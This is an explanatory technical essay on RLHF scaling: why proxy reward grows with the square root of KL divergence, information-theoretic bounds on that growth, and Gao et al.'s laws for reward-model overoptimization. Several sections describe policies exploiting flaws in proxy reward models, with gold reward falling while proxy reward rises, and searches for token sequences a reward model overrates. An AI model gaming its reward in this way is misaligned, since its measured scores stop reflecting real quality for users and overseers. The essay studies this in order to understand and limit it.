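# The relationship between reward and the square root of KL divergence in RLHF

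## What Bai et al. measured in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which a language model's reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from where it began. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for making language models more helpful. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, researchers fit a scoring model to those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores, or rewards. The paper based the finding on plotted training curves and offered a short argument for why the relationship might hold, along with some conjectures about its uses.

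### The training loop

Bai and colleagues followed a method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had used at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). First, people see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The researchers then take a language model, add an output that gives a single number, and train it on these comparisons until the preferred response tends to get the higher number. This is the reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model.

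The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores the finished response. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

Bai and colleagues used open-ended dialogue as their task. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Most of the experiments used a dataset of about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

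Bai et al. measured KL divergence from each initial policy, a language model they had already fine-tuned to imitate a large model prompted with helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. A policy with a KL of zero therefore already behaves like a fairly polite assistant, and its output is quite different from raw internet text.

### KL divergence and how researchers estimate it

Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives response y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the initial policy gives it. The KL divergence is

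KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response. Researchers average the result over many prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies give every response the same probability.

KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although people in the field often call it "KL distance". Swapping the two policies generally changes its value. In the order used here, the average is over the trained policy's own responses, so KL becomes large when that policy favours responses the initial policy would almost never have written. Responses that the trained policy has almost stopped producing add very little.

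Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the initial policy gives each half the time. Training then shifts the policy towards A. The last column, d, is the square root of the KL divergence.

| Chance of A after training | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.83 |

Increasing the shift from 10 points to 20 quadruples the KL and doubles d. Favouring A can raise this policy's KL to at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the initial policy already gave A half the time. If the initial policy had given A only once in a hundred tries, a policy that always gave A would have a KL of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A KL of 10 nats corresponds to always giving a response that the initial policy would have given about once in 22,000 tries.

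Real runs can go much further than that, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. A 32-token response reaches 100 nats if the trained policy makes each token, on (geometric) average, about 23 times likelier than the initial policy did. KL therefore depends on length, and the same drift per token adds up to four times as much over 128 tokens as over 32.

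Nobody can compute the sum in the definition exactly for a modern language model, because the set of possible responses is infinite. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which researchers sample responses from the trained policy, compute ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] for each, and take the mean. This needs little beyond what training already produces, since each log-ratio is the difference between the two models' total log-probabilities for the same text. Bai and colleagues likewise estimated KL from samples the policy produced during training.

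The estimate is right on average but noisy. For the policy above that gives A 90% of the time, each A contributes +0.59 and each B contributes −1.61, so the long-run mean is 0.37. But a batch with one of each gives −0.51, although KL divergence can't be negative. Amini and colleagues warn of this problem and propose an estimator with variance no higher than the basic one's. Large batches also reduce the noise, but some of the scatter in any plot of reward against d comes from error in estimating d.

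### What a unit of reward means

Reward-model scores have a definite scale. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to treat the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, and Bai and colleagues use the same relation:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean that A has an even chance of winning. With a lead of 1, A should win about 73% of the time, with a lead of 2 about 88%, and with a lead of 3 about 95%. One unit is worth about 174 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system that Bai and colleagues used for human comparisons of their models.

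Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. Two reward models may therefore have quite different zero points. To put several on one plot, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's mean score on a held-out set of several thousand samples.

Bai et al. also checked the predicted percentages against crowdworkers' choices on comparisons that the reward models had not seen. Predictions from models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched those choices. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning the higher-scored response won somewhat more often than predicted. The check covers only the range of scores in the comparison data, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards the top of that range and past it.

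Whether the line is straight depends on this choice of scale. Bai and colleagues concede that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, apart from precedent and simplicity. Squaring a positive score, or capping it smoothly, would preserve every ranking of responses but bend the line.

### The runs

Bai and colleagues trained policies with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. The sizes come from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They took 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and had a large language model write another 369,000, showing it about ten good human queries at a time as examples. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds of prompt, so they mixed them.

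The reward included a KL penalty, a deduction for drifting from the initial policy:

total reward = reward-model score − 0.001 × KL

The coefficient on the KL penalty is tiny. Bai and colleagues note that KL typically stayed below 100 nats, and at 100 nats the penalty deducts only 0.1 from the reward, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected that they could have dropped it. The penalty barely restrained the policies, so it is unlikely to have caused the curve's shape, although PPO still limited each update. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, but *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course lists recent recipes for tool-using models, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have none.

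The main evidence came from two sets of runs. In one, all seven policies trained against the same 52B reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Responses in both sets were limited to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the paper's other RLHF runs. Because KL adds up over tokens, values of d from these plots should not be applied to a model that writes whole pages.

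### What the curves show

When reward-model score is plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence, the training curves are close to straight for a good part of their length. Along such a line, each further unit of reward takes the same increase in d but a larger increase in KL than the one before, and doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL. Increasing d from 1 to 2 adds 3 nats of KL, while increasing it from 9 to 10 adds 19.

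Bai and colleagues are less clear about how long the linear relationship lasts. In their list of contributions, they write that it holds for "much of RLHF training", but in one plot caption they limit it to the early phase and report seeing it in all their RLHF runs. The cautious reading is that the relationship was linear for part of every run, and that the length of that part varied.

When all the policies shared the 52B reward model, the curves for different sizes were also roughly parallel. A small policy and a large one gained about the same reward for the same increase in d, though the large one started from a higher reward. This is arguably more surprising than the curves being nearly straight. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, but there is no equally simple reason for a 52B model and a much smaller one to improve at the same rate.

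The evidence is also weakest for the small models. Their runs were harder to keep stable, so Bai and colleagues cut some short, and the plots do not show how those curves would have continued. They attribute the instability to the data, because nearly all the comparisons involved responses from 52B models and a much smaller model's writing looks unlike anything the reward model had learned to judge.

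The second set of runs, which matched reward model size to policy size, gave less regular curves. When Bai and colleagues scored those policies with a 52B reward model, those trained against small reward models eventually did poorly. Evidently, a policy's KL divergence from the initial policy can keep growing without any improvement in its score from a better reward model.

### The split-data test

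A rising score may mean that the responses are improving or that the policy is finding responses the reward model overrates. Asking people to compare snapshots of the policy would help to distinguish these, but it is slow and expensive, so Bai et al. adapted the idea of a held-out test set. They split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the "train" reward model and used the "test" reward model only to score its responses.

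The two scores stayed close early in training. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in most detail, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the test model began giving the policy a lower average score than the train model did. From then on, part of the measured reward reflected quirks of one half of the data. Bai and colleagues interpreted this as overoptimization, which means training so hard on an imperfect score that it stops being a good guide to quality. Every run ended with a gap of this kind. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones, and at 200,000 samples they also separated the seven policies more sharply.

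The test can expose a problem more easily than it can rule one out. Both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers judging the same sorts of conversation, so a mistake common to both halves of the data would raise both scores, and Bai and colleagues say the experiments are not conclusive. When crowdworkers compared snapshots from a later run, the Elo scores predicted by the reward model proved significantly too high. Much of the excess came from a mismatch between the training prompts and the conversations the crowdworkers actually had.

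### What the plots leave out

Bai and colleagues judged by eye that the relationship was "approximately linear" and did not fit a formula to the curves. They report no slope or error bar for the line, and they do not compare the square root with other powers of KL. Elsewhere in the paper, they do give a formula for reward-model accuracy as a function of model size and amount of data.

All the data came from one laboratory, Anthropic, and from rather few people. When the researchers vetted their crowdworkers, about twenty of them made about 80% of the comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The reward on the vertical axis is a prediction of these crowdworkers' preferences.

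*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported a similar result from runs at OpenAI. Reward-model scores were roughly linear in the square root of KL, but the curves bent at low KL, and a straight line fitted to part of a curve predicted the rest badly.

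## Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues explained their straight line with an argument about small changes to the policy. They also noted that the curves resemble those from a much simpler procedure, drawing many responses from the initial policy and keeping the best. Both ideas lead to a square root, but for different reasons, and the argument about small changes fails once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

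### Small changes

Suppose training changes the probability of each response y slightly, from π₀(y) to π₀(y) · (1 + ε·s(y)). Here s(y) is positive for responses that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, and ε sets the size of the change. The rise in mean reward over the initial policy is proportional to ε. KL has its minimum, zero, at the initial policy, so its slope there is zero and it grows with ε² when ε is small. Doubling ε therefore doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL, so the gain grows with √KL.

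The argument would fail if the initial policy were already at a peak of reward, since a small change would then gain almost nothing. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody had optimised that policy for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at one.

They stopped at the proportionality, but the slope takes only two more lines. Write σ for the standard deviation of reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt, τ for the standard deviation of s, and ρ for the correlation between reward and s. For small ε,

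gain = ε·σ·τ·ρ  and  KL = ½·ε²·τ²

Eliminating ε·τ gives

gain = √2 · σ · ρ · √KL

For small changes, ε·s(y) is the change in the log-probability of y, so ρ is the correlation between a response's reward and the change in its log-probability. If training raises log-probabilities strictly in proportion to reward, ρ is 1. If the policy also changes in ways that don't affect reward, such as starting to greet the user, those changes increase KL without increasing reward, and ρ falls.

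The line is straight only while σ·ρ stays constant. By the same formula, the parallel lines for policies of different sizes would mean that small and large models have about the same σ·ρ, but the formula doesn't explain why they would.

The approximation also requires ε·s(y) to be small, so no response's probability can change by a large factor. At 5 nats the change is already large, because the trained policy's responses have become about 150 times more likely on geometric average. The runs at Anthropic could go well beyond 5 nats.

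### Selection

Now suppose the policy learns nothing new and only becomes pickier about what it already writes. For a given KL, the policy with the highest mean reward is the exponentially tilted one:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(λ·r(y))

A larger λ means a stronger preference for high scores. If reward under the initial policy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting slides the whole bell curve upwards by λσ² and leaves its width alone. The KL is λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

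gain = σ · √(2·KL)

This is the slope formula with ρ = 1, except that it is now exact at any distance.

Best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, comes close to this optimum. Its KL has a well-known formula. Let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Under the initial policy u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

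KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table uses this formula for normal reward with σ = 1.

| n | KL (nats) | Mean gain | Gain / √KL | Gain from tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.33 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the possible gain, and a plot of its reward against d would look like a straight line.

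Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It overstates the KL when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats, which is negligible. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is a poor estimate when n is large, because it keeps growing with n while the true KL levels off.

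*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and tilting earn asymptotically equal rewards, under the simplifying assumptions that a model picks each token independently and that reward adds up over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this to models whose next token depends on earlier ones. The guarantee is that the KL between the two resulting policies, divided by response length, goes to zero as responses get longer.

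They also worked out that, for a single draw, the two coincide exactly only when reward has a maximum and its distribution falls away exponentially below it. In that case best-of-n is perfectly efficient, but the gain is σ·(1 − 1/n), which can never exceed σ. Gain divided by √KL therefore drops from 0.76 at n = 10 to 0.41 at n = 1,000. Efficient selection produces a straight line only if reward also has something like a normal upper tail.

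None of this proves that reinforcement learning behaves like selection. With the KL penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the ideal policy is the tilted one with λ = 1,000, which lies at a KL of 500,000 nats if reward is normal with σ = 1. Their runs ended far from that optimum, and we can't infer from the formula for the best policy at each distance whether PPO passes through those policies on the way.

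### The ceiling

Bai and colleagues suggested, as one of their "bolder guesses", that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that an upper bound of this shape exists if reward under the initial policy is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

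The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard way of writing KL as a maximum over functions. It implies that for any suitable function h of the response,

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ E_π[h] − ln E_π₀[exp(h)]

where E_π is the average over the trained policy's responses and E_π₀ the average over the initial policy's. Choose h = λ·(r − m), where m is the initial policy's mean reward and λ is any positive number. The first average becomes λ times the gain. Being sub-Gaussian means that the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2, where σ² is now the variance factor. This equals the variance for a normal distribution and can be larger for others. Rearranging,

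gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and there it gives

gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

The bound holds for every policy, regardless of how it was trained, and exponential tilting reaches it exactly if reward is normally distributed. The idea predates RLHF. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias, the error that arises when analysts use the data to choose which result to report.

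This partly supports the guess by Bai and colleagues. There is a ceiling proportional to √KL, but the line they observed may lie below it. A policy that keeps ρ at 0.5, for example, could produce a straight line at half the ceiling's height. Measuring how close a run came to the ceiling requires comparing its slope with √2·σ, which is difficult because the variance factor depends on rare, high-scoring responses that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning optimised more slowly per unit of KL than best-of-n did, so the reinforcement learning curve was below the ceiling, at least in their setting.

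Mroueh gives another reason the first bound can be loose. If the trained policy's rewards are also sub-Gaussian, a second bound limits the gain, based on that policy's variance factor and the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. This second bound can be tighter than the first when training concentrates rewards in a narrow range.

### Where the line bends

In the two-response example from the earlier table, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the initial policy is right half the time. Gain divided by √KL starts at 0.71, matching the slope formula, and falls to 0.60 by the time the policy is always right. The curve ends there because the reward can't go any higher.

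A lower starting success rate bends the curve upwards. If the initial policy is right only 1% of the time, σ is about 0.1 and the ratio starts at 0.14. Once the policy is always right, the gain is 0.99 for a KL of 4.6 nats, and the ratio has more than tripled to 0.46. Mroueh's bound still holds, because the variance factor here is about eleven times the variance. Extrapolating from the slope early in such a run would badly underestimate the later gains.

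Bai and colleagues wondered whether replacing √KL with a geodesic length might extend the relationship further. This length in effect adds up √KL over many tiny steps along the shortest path between the two policies. In the 50% example, the replacement makes the result worse, lowering the ratio from 0.71 to 0.45.

Heavier tails also bend the line upwards. For sub-gamma reward, whose upper tail can fall off as slowly as an exponential, Mroueh proved a bound with an extra term:

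gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL) + b·KL

where b measures how stretched the tail is. At large KL the second term dominates. If reward under the initial policy follows an exponential distribution with σ = 1, tilting can buy a gain of 10 for 7.6 nats, whereas normal reward with the same σ would allow only 3.9.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a single bound that covers such cases. If the chance of a reward beyond t falls off like exp(−t^θ), the gain from best-of-n grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). Normal tails have θ = 2, which gives the square root. Exponential tails have θ = 1, so the gain can grow in proportion to ln n, and therefore roughly to KL.

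The scale of the score also matters here. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised rewards to powers as high as the tenth while keeping their sign, which makes the tails far heavier.

### Heavy tails

When θ is below 1, there is no ceiling. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They proved that if reward under the initial policy is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

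The construction raises the chance of a reward above a very high threshold t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the mean, and the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, raising the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds more than 10 to the mean, with a KL of about 0.0003 nats.

The variance in this example is finite, so the slope formula still gives a maximum gain of about 0.02. The formula fails because a few responses have become ten trillion times more likely. A small KL therefore does not guarantee a change that is small in the sense the local argument needs.

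Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy that writes random tokens is not a realistic starting point.

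They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33. It was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so there could be sequences that Starling overrates even more. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. A reward model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the practical worry is that it could behave as if it were over the range that training can reach.

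Chi-squared divergence is a measure of change that does react to such cases. It is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the trained policy's responses, so it uses the probability ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm. In the power-law example it comes to about 100 million. It also turns the slope formula into an exact one:

gain = σ · ρ′ · √χ²

where ρ′ is the correlation, under the initial policy, between reward and the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Since ρ′ is at most 1, the gain cannot exceed σ·√χ², and the only condition on the tails is a finite variance. For small changes χ² is about twice the KL, which gives back the local formula.

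Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to bound the gold reward, the score that counts as the truth, when training optimises a proxy reward that only approximates it. If the two have correlation q under the initial policy, then with each gain measured in its own standard deviations,

gold gain ≥ (1/q) · [proxy gain − √((1 − q²)·χ²)]

In the RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, the initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the best chi-squared penalty raised the score to 16.94, and training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs across random seeds (0.27), so it is weak evidence that chi-squared works better in practice.

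The chi-squared bound is safer, but the KL bound is a much better guide to how much reward is available when tails are light, because chi-squared grows exponentially as KL grows steadily. For best-of-1,000 with normally distributed reward, the chi-squared bound limits the gain to 22 standard deviations and the KL bound limits it to 3.44. The true gain is 3.24.

### Far from the start

When reward is normally distributed under the initial policy, selection gives the same straight line at every distance from that policy. At a KL of 8 nats, the slope is the same as at the start, even though the initial policy would match or beat the tilted policy's average reward only about once in 32,000 tries. Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes, but this doesn't follow, because large changes can produce the same line.

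They also suggested that the linear stretch might show where training focuses a model on behaviours it already has, rather than teaching it new ones. But the pass/fail curves above bend even though they come from selection alone, which adds no new behaviour, so a bend doesn't show that a model has learned something new. The distinction also means less at large distances from the initial policy, where "behaviours it already has" must include responses that policy would almost never have produced.

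A plot of reward against d adds the changes at all tokens together, so it can't show whether the small-change reading holds per token. Spread over 32 tokens, 8 nats is only 0.25 nats each. If reward were a sum of small contributions from many tokens, the local argument would apply to each token and the slopes would carry over to the whole response. But such a sum is also roughly normal, so selection predicts the same line. A policy that put all 8 nats into its choice of opening words could also produce that line. The token-by-token log-ratios, which training computes anyway, would distinguish these cases.

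## Where measured reward and real quality part

Bai and colleagues saw two reward models disagree late in training, but neither model measured real quality. Gao and colleagues (posted 2022, published 2023) avoided this problem by treating one reward model as the truth. They could then score any number of responses cheaply and plot both the true score and the optimized score against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

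### A reward model in place of people

In place of human judgment, Gao and colleagues used a 6B-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. They called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on the rest. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these barely beat chance.

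"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy reward model in its main experiments, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model. It shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1. As the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy (d) grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

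This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12M proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

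### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues tried various formulas on their curves and settled on one for each method. For best-of-n, the gold reward is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own fitted values of α and β. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises early on, and β describes how strongly the gains fade as d grows. In the best-of-n law, α is the slope at d = 0. In the reinforcement learning law, α is the gold reward at d = 1, because ln 1 is zero.

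Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One plot caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the law equals β there, so the height is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
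|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of peak height at half the peak's d | 75% | 85% |
| Share of peak height at twice the peak's d | 0% | 61% |

With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, values chosen only for illustration, gold reward peaks at 1.79 standard deviations when d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. Stopping at 5 nats would give 85% of that reward. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises its height to 3.09 standard deviations.

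In the experiments, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. By the formulas above, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy gain that is real is

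Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. It keeps rising however hard the policy is optimised.

Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They associate it with the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is a plausible reading of the coefficients, but they did not test it by separating the two kinds of error.

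Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. That leaves four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The best-of-n law can take all four if α and β may be negative, but the curves Gao and colleagues fitted rose and then fell.

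### How well the laws predicted new data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new gold rewards well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to match the new results. But the sixtyfold increase in n raised KL only from about 6 nats to 10, and its square root, d, from 2.4 to 3.2, an increase of roughly 30%.

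They also fitted the reinforcement learning law to the low-KL part of each curve and extended it to the rest. They had already seen such curves when they chose the formula, so this was not an advance prediction in the same sense. Results were visually similar in a second setting, WebGPT, where a model answers questions using web pages.

The law for reinforcement learning must fail near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. If gold reward is normally distributed with a variance of 1 under the initial policy, the ceiling that Mroueh proved is √2·d. With the illustrative coefficients above, the law exceeds this ceiling when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem and tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, but it needed a third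 coefficient and, at its best, closely resembled the logarithm. Their law therefore can't be used to check the small-change argument of Bai and colleagues, which applies near the starting point.

### What this means for the straight line

The straight line that Bai and colleagues reported is for proxy reward. Both of these laws are for gold reward, which can curve even when proxy reward rises linearly. At the peak of the best-of-n law, for instance, gold reward is only half of what its initial slope would predict, and a plot of proxy reward may not show this shortfall.

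Gao and colleagues partly confirmed the earlier finding for proxy reward. After the early bend, proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d under both methods, except in a few runs with very small proxy models or little data. The best-of-n curves looked straight but were slightly concave, enough that a straight line fit them poorly.

The gold-reward formulas also fit the proxy reward poorly. The fitted β was much smaller, as expected for a nearly straight curve, but the formulas predicted too little proxy reward at high KL because they kept bending after the real curve had straightened out. A straight line missed the early bend. Gao and colleagues left the shape of the proxy curve as an open question, so they offer no formula for predicting the rest of that curve from the beginning of a run.

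The two studies also differed in ways that could affect the shape. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used comparisons from people and a small KL penalty. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used comparisons from a reward model and, in most runs, no KL penalty.

### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n

KL values aren't directly comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, choosing among 60,000 responses gives a KL of 10 nats, which is about as far as Gao and colleagues went. Reinforcement learning reaches a given gold reward at a much higher KL, and its gold reward also starts to fall at a higher KL.

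One reason is that best-of-n changes the policy only by selecting on reward, which, as the previous section showed, achieves nearly the most reward possible for a given KL. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that increase KL without affecting reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, although it gives clean trends within one method.

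Without a KL penalty, KL in the reinforcement learning runs grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a plot of reward against d looks much like a plot of reward against training time.

The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward, even though it used KL less efficiently.

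### The KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is still reliable. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy, and found that the curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL, but the gold reward there was about the same as an unpenalised run's at that KL. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also raised the *proxy* reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

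They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, even without an explicit penalty. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that a KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty worked better than early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and used GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the results. The 3B model beat the reference responses 52.8% of the time with the penalty,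 but only 44.2% of the time without it, even with early stopping. The 0.5B model gained about four percentage points from training with the penalty and nothing from training without it.

The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because they searched for its best strength. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also made only one update per batch of responses, so it lacked PPO's indirect limit. This may be why the explicit penalty helped more than it did at OpenAI.

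Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the penalty measures KL from a recent copy of the policy, replaced at regular intervals, instead of from the initial policy. In theory, the ideal policy after i resets matches the one under an ordinary penalty with its strength divided by i. But on a summarisation task with an 8B gold reward model, resets beat every ordinary penalty they tried for a 1B policy. The gold model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, against 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. Resets helped in three of the four models tested and made almost no difference in the fourth. The training path evidently affects the gold reward, so KL from the initial policy cannot determine it alone, even within reinforcement learning.

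### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This leaves no proxy reward to plot, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls as KL grows (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

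The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Under loose KL constraints, the 6.9B models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the training data.

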